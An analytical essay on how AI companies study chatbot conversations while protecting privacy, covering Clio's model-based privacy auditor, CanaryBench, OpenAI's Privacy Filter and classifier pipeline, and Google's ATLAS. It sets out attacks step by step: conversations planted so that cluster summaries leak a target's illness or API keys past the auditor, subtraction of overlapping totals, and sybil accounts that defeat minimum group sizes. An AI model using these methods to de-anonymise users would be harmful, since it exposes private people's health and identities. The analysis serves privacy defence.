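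Microsoft's later studies are much larger. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified 37.5 million Copilot conversations with what they call an "eyes-off" pipeline, in which no researcher reads the conversations. They mostly published the rank order of topics rather than counts. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) extended the pipeline to over 500,000 health conversations from January 2026.

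In the health study, after the conversations are scrubbed and summarised, a classifier assigns each conversation one of 12 purposes and records whom the question is about and which symptoms or conditions the user mentions. Another model receives batches of summaries with these attributes, groups them by what the users were trying to do, and gives each group a name, such as "Finding a Local Healthcare Provider".

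Costa-Gomes and colleagues state no minimum size for these groups. They print only the five most common topics for each of six purposes, and the smallest topic printed accounts for 4.9% of its category. Even if that category held only 1% of the conversations, or about 5,000, the topic would cover about 245 conversations. Printing only the most common topics therefore has much the same effect as a minimum size for readers of the paper, but it would not protect users from an employee who could see the full list.

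To check the classifier, clinicians labelled a sample of conversations "that were available for human review". This seems to conflict with the description of the study as "eyes-off" and with the paper's statement that no researcher saw raw conversations at any point, but the sample may have come from another source.

### Recovering a withheld number

A reader can sometimes work out a number that a company has withheld. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations sorted by how frustrated the user was. If a study reports 70% as "low" and 29% as "medium", but withholds "high" because too few users fall into it, a reader can subtract to find that exactly one conversation was "high".

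This works because every conversation gets one answer from a fixed list and the figure for only one answer is missing. Statistical agencies often withhold a second number for this reason. If the study left out "medium" as well, the reader would learn only that 30 conversations were either medium or high. Rounding also helps in larger clusters. In a cluster of 1,000, if the same two percentages were rounded to whole numbers, the reader could work out only that the missing answer covered between 2 and 20 conversations.

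Clusters with written descriptions reveal less. Anthropic publishes the number of conversations in each study, so a reader can subtract the conversations in the published clusters to find how many are missing. But this gives only a single total for everything Anthropic dropped or removed, and doesn't show what those conversations were about.

Anthropic does not treat recovery by subtraction as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That seems right for this example, because knowing that one user was very frustrated does not help anyone find that user. In the European regulators' example, subtraction exposed the sixth engineer's salary because the reader could find out who the engineer was. The danger grows when the category is sensitive and the reader already knows who is likely to be in the cluster.

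### Text that a whole group shares

Large clusters are good at hiding details that appear in only one conversation, but they don't hide details that most of the conversations share, because a cluster's description is meant to report what its conversations have in common.

Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack the clusters from its 2026 pilot. One cluster grouped many unrelated users who had been working with the same software, and its description retained enough distinctive wording for the researchers to identify the software, with high confidence, as a popular open-source project. They could not connect the project to any identifiable user, and Anthropic did not count the finding as a violation of its privacy standard.

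If a company's staff all paste the same internal template into Claude, its wording could also appear in most of the summaries in a cluster. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, because the tool requires many unrelated users per cluster and the pilot excluded its business customers. But excluding business customers helps less than it seems to, since people also use personal accounts for work. The threshold also counts distinct accounts without checking whether their owners are unrelated, so 200 colleagues would count as 200 users.

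Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies. Higher minimums would rule out small companies and little-used tools, but a large employer could still meet them. Anthropic also plans to change how the model writes descriptions so that they retain fewer distinctive phrases, which addresses the cause more directly.

### CanaryBench

Mehta (2026) built *CanaryBench* to measure how much a threshold helps. The test plants made-up identifying strings in artificial conversations and checks whether they appear in the cluster descriptions. Mehta generated 3,000 short conversations on 24 topics and planted strings in about 60% of them, including email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and unique phrases. K-means sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained planted strings.

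In the main test, each cluster's description quoted example conversations from that cluster, and the descriptions leaked at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters (96%). Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and added a program that blanks out text formatted like an identifier. With both defences, the leaks fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

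| | No defences | Minimum of 25 plus redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Published clusters | 54 | 32 |
| Published clusters containing planted strings | 52 | 32 |
| Clusters whose description leaked a string | 50 | 0 |
| Planted strings in the published clusters | 1,835 | 1,699 |
| Strings leaked | 51 | 0 |

The 96% is less alarming than it looks. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, or 2.8%, because a description quotes only a little of its cluster. Mehta acknowledges that a leak is close to inevitable when most conversations contain a planted string and the description copies from them. Clio's descriptions are not meant to quote anyone. Mehta's benchmark also includes a version that lists keywords without quoting, but the paper reports no measurements for it.

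Mehta never tested the two defences separately, so the experiment doesn't directly show how much the threshold contributed. The published numbers suggest it contributed little. All 32 clusters that passed the threshold contained planted strings. If the clustering was the same in both runs, the threshold removed at most 20 of the 50 leaking clusters, and the other 30 or more would still have leaked without the redaction program.

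According to the paper, the redaction program removed emails, phone numbers, ZIP codes and "canary-like patterns" (canaries are the planted strings). This made its task easy, because a filter written to match the format of the planted strings will find them. The code in the appendix covers only the first three, so it is unclear how the unique phrases would have been removed. The scoring may also have overstated how well the defence worked, because it counts a leak only if the whole string appears unchanged. If a planted address ended in a ZIP code, removing the ZIP code would be enough for the leak to be scored as prevented, even with the street and house number still in place.

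Mehta recommends setting the minimum group size at 25 conversations or higher, but tested only 25. Because the minimum counts conversations rather than users, a group made up entirely of Ruth's 60 evenings with Claude would meet it.

The experiment is more informative about how much data a threshold removes. The threshold dropped 22 of the 54 clusters (about 41%), but those clusters contained only 136 of the 1,835 planted strings. If the strings were spread evenly, the threshold removed only about 7% of the conversations.

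## Using a model to check summaries for private information

Before analysts see a cluster, a model reads its name and description and scores them from 1 to 5 for privacy. Clio deletes any cluster that scores 1 or 2. Tamkin and colleagues call this model the privacy auditor. They also used it to measure how well the rest of the pipeline works, so most of their evidence for Clio's privacy rests on the auditor's judgement. (Anthropic skips the check in safety investigations, as it does the minimum sizes.)

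### The five-point scale

Higher scores mean more privacy. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate each score with something a user might ask:

| Score | What the text gives away | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual or a very small group | Advice on a résumé, with the résumé attached | Deleted |
| 2 | A specific organisation, community or institution | A jingle for a start-up called Golden Gate Widgets and Gadgets | Deleted |
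| 3 | Enough to narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people | An email inviting family to visit Springfield, Ohio | Kept |
| 4 | Mostly general details that identify someone only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop | Kept |
| 5 | Nothing that identifies anyone | An analogy for the difference between lists and sets in Python | Kept |

The auditor's prompt contains its own wording of the scale and 12 further examples. Three score 1, three score 2, one scores 4 and five score 5. None scores 3, so the prompt includes no example of a description that only just passes.

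The scale measures whether a text identifies someone, regardless of how sensitive it is. In the prompt's examples, descriptions of a user's severe suicidal thoughts and of sexually explicit role-play both score 5, while a job application to a seafood restaurant in a named town in Maine scores 2. This fits the principle that a sensitive fact about a large, anonymous population does not harm anyone.

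The treatment of names is less consistent. The prompt lists names, locations and proper nouns under score 1, yet the email about Springfield, Ohio scores 3 and questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris score 5. A cluster with any detail that could identify a specific company should score 2, even if the company is huge and the cluster is harmless. Tamkin and colleagues accept that their privacy measures may hide some clusters about public figures and organisations.

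The model has to write a justification before it gives a score. It receives only the cluster's name and description, so it has no information about how many accounts the cluster contains, or whether a detail came from one conversation or all of them.

If the description of Ruth Calloway's cluster says only that people wanted help telling an employer about Parkinson's disease, it should score 5. If it mentions a bookkeeper at a boatyard in a small harbour town, the score is hard to predict. The model could give it a 1 for identifying a small number of people, or a 4, like the prompt's example of a second-year computer science student, whom a reader could identify only with the right context. Ruth's colleagues have the context to identify her, so a score of 4 offers some protection from strangers but very little from people who know her.

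### Estimating how many people fit

To tell a 2 from a 3, the auditor has to judge roughly how many people a description could fit. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, tested whether language models can do this. They collected 220 texts, mostly Reddit posts but also 40 chatbot conversations, and used published statistics to work out how many people matched the details in each. The counts ranged from one person to 56 million.

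The BRANCH method estimates k, the number of people who have all the listed attributes, as n × P, where n is a population and P is the probability that a member of it has them all. A model orders the attributes and identifies which ones depend on which others. It then estimates each probability separately, for example the share of a town's technology workers who are mothers, and a program multiplies the results. BRANCH came within a factor of five of the right answer 73% of the time, and did better than models that estimated k directly through reasoning.

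Those models often treated related attributes as independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of a town's 100,000 people are autistic and 7% have social anxiety. Multiplying the two rates gives 70 people with both. If half of the autistic people have social anxiety, the true number is 500. The mistake overstates the risk here, but it can also make people with a rare combination of attributes, such as being 25 and having Parkinson's, look common.

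Clio's auditor has a harder task than the models in this experiment, because Zheng and colleagues gave those models a list of the personal details in each text. The auditor has to find the details itself and weigh them in a single pass. It needs only a rough answer, but if an estimate of "a few thousand" is off by a factor of five, the true number could be several hundred people. Zheng and colleagues also found that estimates were much less accurate when they varied a lot between attempts, which suggests that a company could run the auditor several times and have a person review the inconsistent cases. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) suggests that developers can also use BRANCH to tune a prompt automatically, because it produces a single number to improve.

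### One model as both filter and measure

The auditor deletes clusters that it classifies as private, and Tamkin and colleagues judged Clio by the share of text that the same auditor classifies as private. If the auditor fails to detect some kind of leak, Clio publishes the leak and the evaluation counts it as a success. For example, if the auditor classified "boatyard bookkeeper" as a generic occupation, Ruth's description would pass the filter and improve Clio's measured privacy.

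The other safeguards may well miss the same private details as the auditor. In 2024 the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cluster descriptions and audited them, so a detail it treated as harmless when writing would probably pass the audit too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that private information could survive several stages if the stages' failures are correlated. *Urania* (2025), which describes Google's formally private alternative, makes the related objection that Clio's privacy guarantee is hard to state exactly because it depends on the properties of the models involved, including the auditor, which is itself a prompted model.

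Using a different large model might not help much. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) had 13 models and 677 people rate how private 250 texts were, including emails, reviews and posts about mental health. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

- The people scored only 0.39.
- The seven commercial models scored 0.84, and the three from OpenAI 0.98.
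- The two smallest open models scored 0.13, which suggests that a cheap auditor would be unreliable.

The larger models also came close to the average human rating, so they are a reasonable substitute for a survey of what people consider private. But a survey can't establish whether a text identifies someone. Most people would see nothing private in a mention of a boatyard bookkeeper, even though that detail could be enough to identify the person. Models that agree this closely with people would probably make the same mistakes.

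Mehta's planted strings avoid the problem because pattern matching can find them without a model's judgment. But Mehta points out that pattern matching misses descriptive identifiers, such as a reference to a developer in Palo Alto who posted about a start-up on a particular date.

### How accurate is the auditor?

Tamkin and colleagues built a test set of 1,237 examples to validate the auditor. Of these, 607 were clean descriptions from a real Clio run. People and models made the other 630 by subtly inserting fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, into clean descriptions. The auditor put 98% of the examples on the correct side of the cut-off.

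That leaves about 25 errors. Tamkin and colleagues do not say how many were missed leaks and how many were false alarms. If all 25 were missed leaks, the auditor missed 4% of the private examples.

The result is good evidence that the auditor notices when someone adds an identifying detail to an otherwise general description. It is less clear whether the auditor would catch other leaks. The test covers only private details that its designers thought of, and the kinds they report are mostly ones the prompt already warns about. A real description could also expose someone through several details that each look ordinary but together identify the person.

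The test also used only cluster descriptions, so the 98% doesn't show how accurate the auditor is on a long transcript. Tamkin and colleagues still used it to score whole conversations and their summaries, which produced the figures of 10% and 1.5% for private content.

### No private clusters found

At the final stage of the same evaluation, the auditor gave almost all of the cluster descriptions a 5, a few a 4 and none a lower score. Tamkin and colleagues describe the remaining private information as "undetectable" on their evaluations. Anthropic makes a stronger claim on a help page for users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, saying that testing has validated that Clio's outputs contain no identifiable private information.

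According to the paper, the auditor scored the clusters right after the step that writes their descriptions, before the filter ran. The clean result therefore apparently means that the filter had nothing to delete in this run. Scoring the clusters after the filter would almost guarantee a clean result, because the same model would already have deleted any cluster it would have scored badly.

The size of the test is uncertain because the paper's text gives 5,000 conversations, but its table of runs lists 25,000 for the same evaluation. The 5,000 may have been a subset. The paper doesn't give the number of clusters, which would be more useful.

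When a check finds no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate depends on how many clusters were checked. Suppose each cluster has the same probability p of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of finding no leaks in N clusters is then (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the leak rate of about 3/N. Finding no leaks in 100 clusters is therefore compatible with a leak rate of up to about 3%.

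If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in Anthropic's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would make 50 clusters and the bound would be about 6%. With 25,000 conversations, or 250 clusters, the bound would be 1.2%, but a run with 3,000 clusters could still contain up to 36 leaks. The bound assumes that the auditor catches every leak. If it catches only half, the bound doubles.

A second illustration shows how the auditor could be a good filter and a poor measure at the same time. Suppose that one cluster in 1,000 leaks, and that the auditor is wrong 2% of the time about both leaking and clean clusters. Out of 100,000 clusters, the results would be:

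| | Auditor deletes | Auditor keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that leak | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Clean clusters | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,096 | 97,904 | 100,000 |

More than 95% of the deleted clusters would contain no private information. This is acceptable for a filter, because deleting 2% of the clusters would cut the leak rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 49,000. But using the auditor to measure the original leak rate would badly overestimate it, giving 2.1% when the true rate was 0.1%.

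The auditor probably raises fewer false alarms than this on ordinary text. It marked only 1.5% of the conversation summaries as private, so it must have wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of them. Tamkin and colleagues made the test set difficult on purpose, which may explain the higher error rate there. The illustration's improvement from one in 1,000 to one in 49,000 is less certain, because it requires the auditor to catch 98% of the leaks that occur in practice, including kinds missing from the test set.

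### Leaks that the auditor passed

Annamalai and colleagues tested the auditor on a different kind of leak. They had planted conversations in their local rebuild of Clio so that a cluster's description would reveal an invented patient's disease. The attack worked on 163 clusters across four model families. They then ran the auditor on each description twice, once with a model from the family that had written it and once with Claude Sonnet 4.5, to see whether a stronger model would do better.

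| Models running Clio | Clusters that revealed the disease | Flagged by an auditor from the same family | Flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Clio would have published all 163. Of these, 57.7% got the top score of 5, although Annamalai and colleagues had not tried to disguise the patients' details in this version of the attack. The auditors' justifications were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common demographic information, and that the symptoms and illnesses were generic.

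By the same arithmetic as before, zero detections in 163 attempts puts the auditor's detection rate for such leaks below about 2%, compared with an accuracy of 98% on Anthropic's own test. All 163 clusters came from one attack on one kind of medical chat, so the result doesn't show how well the auditor would detect other leaks. It does show that a high score on inserted names and addresses is little evidence that the auditor can detect leaks made of ordinary details.

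The auditors' judgments were defensible under their prompt, since descriptions like these can fit thousands of people. The descriptions exposed one person only because the attacker had written every other conversation in the cluster and already knew the target's age, gender and five symptoms. The text of a description does not show what an attacker wrote or already knew.

This probably explains why the stronger model did no better. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep improving Clio's safeguards by switching to newer Claude models, but a newer model will still lack the information it needs if it answers the same question from the same two sentences.

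Anthropic could change the question and ask the auditor whether someone who already knows a member of the cluster would learn anything sensitive. But the answer would be yes for nearly every cluster about health, debt or divorce, so Clio would have to delete some of its most useful findings.

### The dispute over what counts as private

Whether the auditor failed on these 163 clusters depends partly on whether the claims made for Clio ever covered age, gender and illness. Neither Tamkin and colleagues' definition of private information nor their five-point scale lists any of the three, and the auditor's prompt treats a description of suicidal thoughts as fully private. Annamalai and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that the claims explicitly include all three.

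The definition itself gives Annamalai and colleagues a better argument, because it covers anything that could identify a person or a small group. An age, a gender and a few symptoms can do that together.

Anthropic's more recent documents also support them. In the threat model Anthropic published in August 2026, the example of attribute disclosure is inferring that someone has a serious medical condition, which is what the attack does. Anthropic disputes that the attack is practical, and considers planting conversations far too difficult for what an attacker would gain.

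So both sides would call it a privacy failure if an attacker learned a real patient's disease this way. The auditor's scale doesn't capture that failure because it measures how much a text narrows down someone's identity, not what the text reveals to a reader who already knows who the person is.

In its current threat model, Anthropic says that the acceptable size of a group depends on how sensitive the subject is. Narrowing a cluster to twenty people matters much less if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship. The 2024 scale uses the same cut-off for both.

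Annamalai and colleagues answer the objection about definitions by pointing to their attack on API keys, which they count among the proper nouns that Clio's prompt forbids. An API key is plainly private, and the auditor's prompt asks about unique identifiers, so the auditor might well have caught these leaks. But the researchers report the auditor's scores only for the medical clusters.

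## Counting fixed categories instead of writing summaries

The attack by Annamalai and colleagues worked because a model writes Clio's output, and written text can contain almost anything. In OpenAI's classifier pipeline, researchers instead draw up lists of categories in advance, a model picks a category for each message, and the researchers see only the totals.

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study consumer use of ChatGPT up to July 2025. The sample was 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study. The United Nations University reports that the study excluded business and education accounts, under-18s and people who weren't logged in.

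OpenAI first removes account identifiers and runs the messages through Privacy Filter, its own tool for masking PII. GPT-5 then gives each message one label from a set defined in a prompt. Five classifiers cover whether the message relates to work, what it is about, what the user intends, how satisfied the user seems, and which job task it resembles. According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, nobody looked at the content of the messages during the analysis.

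Ruth Calloway's request for help with her email would probably be labelled work-related, "Writing" and "Doing", the intent label for tasks such as drafting text. None of these labels can contain her age, her town or the boatyard. In the published results, her message would be among the 40% labelled "Doing".

Annamalai and colleagues say the pipeline uses five classifiers with up to 333 labels each and publishes only results aggregated across 100 users. The first two figures match the original paper by Chatterji and colleagues. The 333 labels belong to the most detailed classifier, which uses a list of work activities from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, with some additions. Chatterji and colleagues state the 100-user minimum where they describe their employment data, in a sentence that says "none of our analyses" report on smaller groups, so it could apply to the whole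 study or only to the part about jobs. This ambiguity makes little difference to the main results, since three topics account for nearly 80% of conversations, but it would matter a great deal for a detailed breakdown.

### How good is Privacy Filter?

OpenAI (2025) described Privacy Filter in August 2025 as a tool for masking personal details in training data, and claimed state-of-the-art precision without giving figures. In April 2026 it released a version that anyone can download, with a model card that gives figures. OpenAI uses a different, fine-tuned version internally, so the results below do not apply directly to the ChatGPT study.

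Privacy Filter labels text rather than rewriting it. It marks every token as harmless or as part of one of eight kinds of detail: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole passage, so a phone number comes out as one item instead of scattered digits. Ages, jobs and illnesses are not on the list, so the tool, like Presidio, would leave most of Ruth's quasi-identifiers in place.

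OpenAI (2026) reports that on a large synthetic benchmark, Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it masked was personal. On invented medical consultations and legal questions, these figures fell to 80% and 41%. The second figure fell partly because that dataset counts only the author's own details as personal, so masking anyone else's name counts as a mistake. Training the tool on a tenth of the dataset raised both figures to 96%.

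Privacy Filter relies heavily on nearby words. OpenAI wrote short English examples in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the detail, came after it, or was missing, and measured how many details the tool found:

| Detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |
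| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All eight kinds | 86% | 71% | 58% |

People paste bare numbers into chatbots, such as in a table copied from a spreadsheet. They also explain things once and refer back to them later. In another test, the user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. Privacy Filter found fewer of these numbers as the gap grew. OpenAI attributes this to a lack of such examples in training, but the model's design must contribute too. In each of its eight layers, a token can draw on only the 128 tokens on either side, so nothing more than 1,024 tokens away can affect its label.

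With the clue first, the tool found 96% of details in English and between 72% and 82% in 11 other languages. (The model card gives both 86% and 96% for what looks like the same English test, so the gap between languages may be smaller than it appears.)

Outside tests were less favorable. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested the tool on 32 datasets using F1, which combines the share of details found with the share of masking that was correct. The tool scored 0.86 on synthetic personal data, 0.60 on customer support and 0.46 on medical and legal text. It still beat Presidio on all of these, but did much worse on non-Latin scripts.

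*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on redacting 200 realistic documents. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1, and the best large models with tools averaged 0.71. Eighty-five people also did some of the redaction. They agreed with the benchmark on 89% of the details that always need masking but on only 48% of those that need it in some contexts, and a scrubber can't fully satisfy people who disagree about what it should remove.

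### Why missed details matter less here

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), which introduces a rival to Privacy Filter, found phone numbers in 0.41% of WildChat conversations. At that rate, about 4,500 of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations would include a phone number. If the tool missed 8% of them, as it did when the clue came before the number, about 360 would go undetected. With no clues, about 3,100 would go undetected.

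But none of those numbers could appear in the results, because the classifiers can only return labels. In a pipeline like Microsoft's, a model writes new text from whatever the scrubber leaves, so a missed number could end up in a summary. In OpenAI's pipeline, scrubbing mainly protects users from anyone who handles the messages before the counting, such as an engineer investigating a faulty classifier. OpenAI says Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool, and the ChatGPT study doesn't rely on it to anonymise the messages.

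Even after a good scrubber has removed personally identifiable information (PII), an engineer reading the logs can still see sensitive information. *Trust No Bot* (2024) categorised 5,000 WildChat conversations by task and sensitive topic, and found that users often disclose sensitive information that PII detectors don't look for.

Using a fixed set of labels limits how much information an attacker can extract from each message. Each API key that Annamalai and colleagues extracted from their rebuild of Clio had 24 characters, drawn from 36 possibilities, so it contained 24 × log₂ 36, or about 124 bits of information. A choice among 333 labels conveys at most log₂ 333, or about 8.4 bits. An attacker who could make the classifier return any label and see the label of every message would still need at least 15 messages to extract one key, and someone who saw only the published totals could not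 extract it.

Revealing Ruth's illness takes fewer bits than revealing an API key. If "neurological illness" is one of the labels, that label alone is enough. A fixed list therefore protects details that nobody thought to ask about, but offers no special protection for details on the list.

In March 2025, six months before the ChatGPT study, OpenAI and MIT studied people's emotional use of ChatGPT by running classifiers over conversations without anyone reading them. The share of conversations that show emotional reliance on a chatbot reveals nothing about an individual, but a record labeling Ruth's account as showing it would be almost as sensitive as the conversation. The pipeline must create these records before counting them, so somebody still has to control access to them.

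### Validating labels nobody can check

A classifier can mislabel messages, and researchers who aren't allowed to read them can't check for errors directly. Chatterji and colleagues instead tested their prompts on public WildChat conversations, comparing the model's labels with those of human annotators. They used 149 conversations, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the method, and the annotators often disagreed with each other.

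A test of 149 conversations is small for a system with 333 work activities. If each conversation gets one label, at least 184 of those activities had no example in the test. Even for a yes-or-no label, an accuracy of 80% measured on 149 conversations would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

Disagreement between annotators is a harder problem than sample size. Annotators should mostly agree on whether Ruth's email is work-related, but they may not agree on whether she was satisfied with the draft, particularly if her last message was "ok". When they disagree, the model's measured accuracy depends on whose answer the researchers use. I would trust the broad shares of work and non-work messages more than any fine-grained result that depends on reading a user's mood.

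WildChat may also not represent typical ChatGPT use. Its users knew that researchers would collect their conversations, so they may have asked for different things. The privacy rule makes this hard to fix, because testing the classifiers on typical ChatGPT messages would require someone to read them. For Clio, by contrast, Tamkin and colleagues had people read conversations and compare them with their summaries.

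Classification errors give users some deniability. If a fifth of the messages labelled "health" are about something else, a reader who finds a user's message in that category can't be certain it was about health. But nobody designed these errors to protect users, and they may be rarest for the clearest and most revealing messages.

### Joining conversations to jobs

Chatterji and colleagues also found that educated users in highly paid professions use ChatGPT more for work. To learn this, they had to combine the message labels with information about users' employment and education, which is risky because a job title and an employer are quasi-identifiers.

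The researchers combined the datasets in a data clean room, a controlled environment that only approved results can leave. An outside vendor held the employment data, according to an article from Harvard, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned aggregates for groups of at least 100 users. Nobody on the research team had direct access to individual users' demographic records.

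The arrangement keeps information about what people typed separate from information about where they work. If one analyst had both tables, Ruth's job and employer could be enough to find her row, and its labels would reveal what she had been doing.

Users' names can also enter the analysis from account records, where masking the text of the messages does not remove them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the share of users with typically feminine names, among those whose names indicate a gender, rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. The result is harmless, but getting it required processing the names.

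### Google's ATLAS

Google's economists combine the two approaches. ATLAS produces written summaries, as Clio does, and then adds fixed economic categories to them. The data come from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and the Gemini API, which developers use to build on Google's models. According to Google's *Understanding the AI economy*, the clustering runs on OCTO (Observation Clustering and Taxonomy Organisation), a Google DeepMind tool.

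One classifier sorts clusters by what users were trying to do, using five categories listed by PPC Land: automating a task, drafting part of something, reviewing and refining, developing ideas, and finding information. Google also matches usage to O*NET tasks. Tasks that call for judgement and problem-solving make up 35% of O*NET tasks but 65% of work interactions with Gemini. People wanted the AI to do the whole job in fewer than 10% of those interactions.

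Labelling each cluster rather than each conversation keeps individual differences out of the result. If a cluster contains 300 requests for help with covering letters, the classifier gives it one intent, even if 60 of the users wanted a finished letter criticised rather than a new one drafted. This is less accurate, but no single user's intent appears in the data. The pipeline still contains the free-text summaries, so the fixed categories mostly protect users from readers of the report. Protection from the small team with access to the dataset depends on the earlier steps.

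ATLAS's filters also remove more than OpenAI's. Annamalai and colleagues note that the filters cover health information as well as contact details, financial records and government identifiers. In Ruth's case, they could delete "Parkinson's" and leave a request for help with an awkward email to an employer. That is an advantage in a study of work, but Google could not use the same filters to study how people ask about their health, which was the purpose of Microsoft's Copilot analysis.

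Google's privacy precautions also limit what ATLAS can measure. ATLAS puts one measure of AI's spread through jobs at about 30%, and PPC Land reports that Google's economists attribute the difference from an earlier estimate partly to stricter privacy thresholds. Rare tasks fall below the minimum size, so it looks as if nobody uses AI for them. TechInformed reports that ATLAS also leaves out Google Workspace, Gemini Enterprise and the content of tasks sent through the paid API. This avoids many conversations about companies' internal business, but may understate professional use.

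### What a fixed list can't find

A classifier can count only the categories its designers chose. Clio's clusters revealed the network of spam accounts although nobody had asked about spam. A classifier with labels for writing, programming and advice would have labeled the same conversations "Writing", and the count for that label might have risen slightly without anyone knowing why.

An "other" category doesn't solve this. Analysts can use it to find that, say, 4% of messages fit nowhere else, but to learn what those messages have in common, they must read them or have a model describe them, which brings back free text. Detail is also lost when a conversation does fit a category, as Ruth's does. Analysts would learn that people use ChatGPT for work emails, but not that some of them need help telling an employer about an illness, which might be more useful to know.

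Companies can let a model draft the list from a sample of conversations, as Wan and colleagues did at Microsoft, and then freeze it so that new conversations can only add to the totals. The model could write a category that identifies someone by mistake, but a person can check 25 category names much more easily than thousands of cluster descriptions. The list will miss anything people start doing after the sample was taken.

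### Crossing several labels

Categories that are broad on their own can become narrow in combination. The finest ChatGPT classifier has 333 labels. Splitting its results by 195 countries and 52 weeks would produce about 3.4 million cells (333 × 195 × 52). Chatterji and colleagues' sample contained 1.58 million messages, so more than half of the cells would be empty, and many of the others would contain a single message.

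Suppose a company publishes every combination of its labels for a sample of one million conversations. Ruth lives in a small country, and her manager knows that she used the chatbot one week in March to write an email for work. He also heard her complain that the draft was useless. With invented but plausible proportions, he can narrow the search as follows:

| Filter he adds | Share that remains | Conversations left |
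|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000,000 |
| Ruth's country | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| The week in March | 1 in 50 | 100 |
| Writing | 1 in 4 | 25 |
| Work-related | 1 in 5 | 5 |
| User dissatisfied | 1 in 5 | 1 |

If the table also gives the subject, he can see that the last remaining conversation was about health. He filtered only on facts he already knew, and no label contains Ruth's name or anything unusual about her. He has to assume that her conversation was in the sample. If it wasn't, he has learned about a stranger and will draw a false conclusion about Ruth, which could harm her just as much.

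A minimum of 100 users would stop him by the fourth row, but only if the company applies it to every cell it publishes. If the company checked only the totals for "Writing" and "health", it would find hundreds of thousands of users behind each and publish the table.

Published counts can be small. Anthropic has released data from the research programme of Handa and colleagues that breaks Claude usage down by country and week. In Andorra, which has fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, the count for 5 to 12 February 2026 includes 15 "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little discussion. This seems harmless, because few people would mind others knowing how they give instructions to a chatbot. Splitting the same 15 conversations by medical topic would pose a greater privacy risk.

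Clio produced these counts from a categorical facet, so the risk extends beyond pipelines like OpenAI's. It arises whenever a company publishes counts for combinations of attributes, regardless of how the model assigned those attributes.

### Subtracting overlapping totals

A minimum group size can fail even when the company applies it to every group. The subtraction described earlier recovered a missing answer within one facet. When groups overlap, a reader can also subtract one published total from another and may get the count for a group below the minimum, even though both totals meet it.

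In another invented example, one report covers 131 bookkeepers in Ruth's region who use the chatbot, 24 of whom asked about health. A second report, on the same region and month, excludes people who work in boatbuilding and covers 130 bookkeepers, 23 of whom asked about health. Each group has more than 100 users. But 131 − 130 = 1 and 24 − 23 = 1, so the only bookkeeper in boatbuilding asked about health, and anyone who knows the boatyard can identify that person.

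Percentages don't necessarily help. If the reports gave 18.3% and 17.7%, a reader could multiply by the group sizes and recover the counts, 24 and 23. Rounding both to 18% would work in this case, because each group could then have either 23 or 24 people who asked about health, and the reader couldn't tell whether the missing bookkeeper was one of them. A third overlapping report might still let the reader work it out.

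Someone reviewing one report at a time would see nothing wrong. The reviewer has to compare each new total with everything already published, including tables from other teams. With 1,000 published totals, there are 499,500 pairs to compare, plus combinations of three or more. Prior approval of queries, as in the clean room, lets the reviewer refuse a group that differs from an earlier one by a few people. The more general remedy is to add random noise to the counts, so that small differences between them mean little.

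### An attack that nobody has run

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have carried out a privacy attack on a classifier pipeline of this kind. Annamalai and colleagues outline how one might work against OpenAI's and Google's systems, but leave building it to future work.

They concede that predefined labels leave an attacker with less to exploit, because there is no summary to manipulate and the risk of extracting open-ended text is low. But they argue that 333 labels still make rare conversations easy to identify, and that an attacker could defeat the 100-user minimum by planting conversations.

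The first argument applies mostly to people who can see each message's label, or to reports with detailed breakdowns like the one Ruth's manager used. It is much weaker against the results Chatterji and colleagues published, which are largely shares of all messages.

The second argument is stronger in principle. Suppose an attacker knows that Ruth is probably the only real user in some narrow category, and uses 99 accounts to send messages that will get the same labels. If Ruth isn't in the category, it has 99 users and the company withholds it. If she is, it has 100 and the company publishes it. The attacker can tell whether she is in it from whether the row appears, whatever number the row shows.

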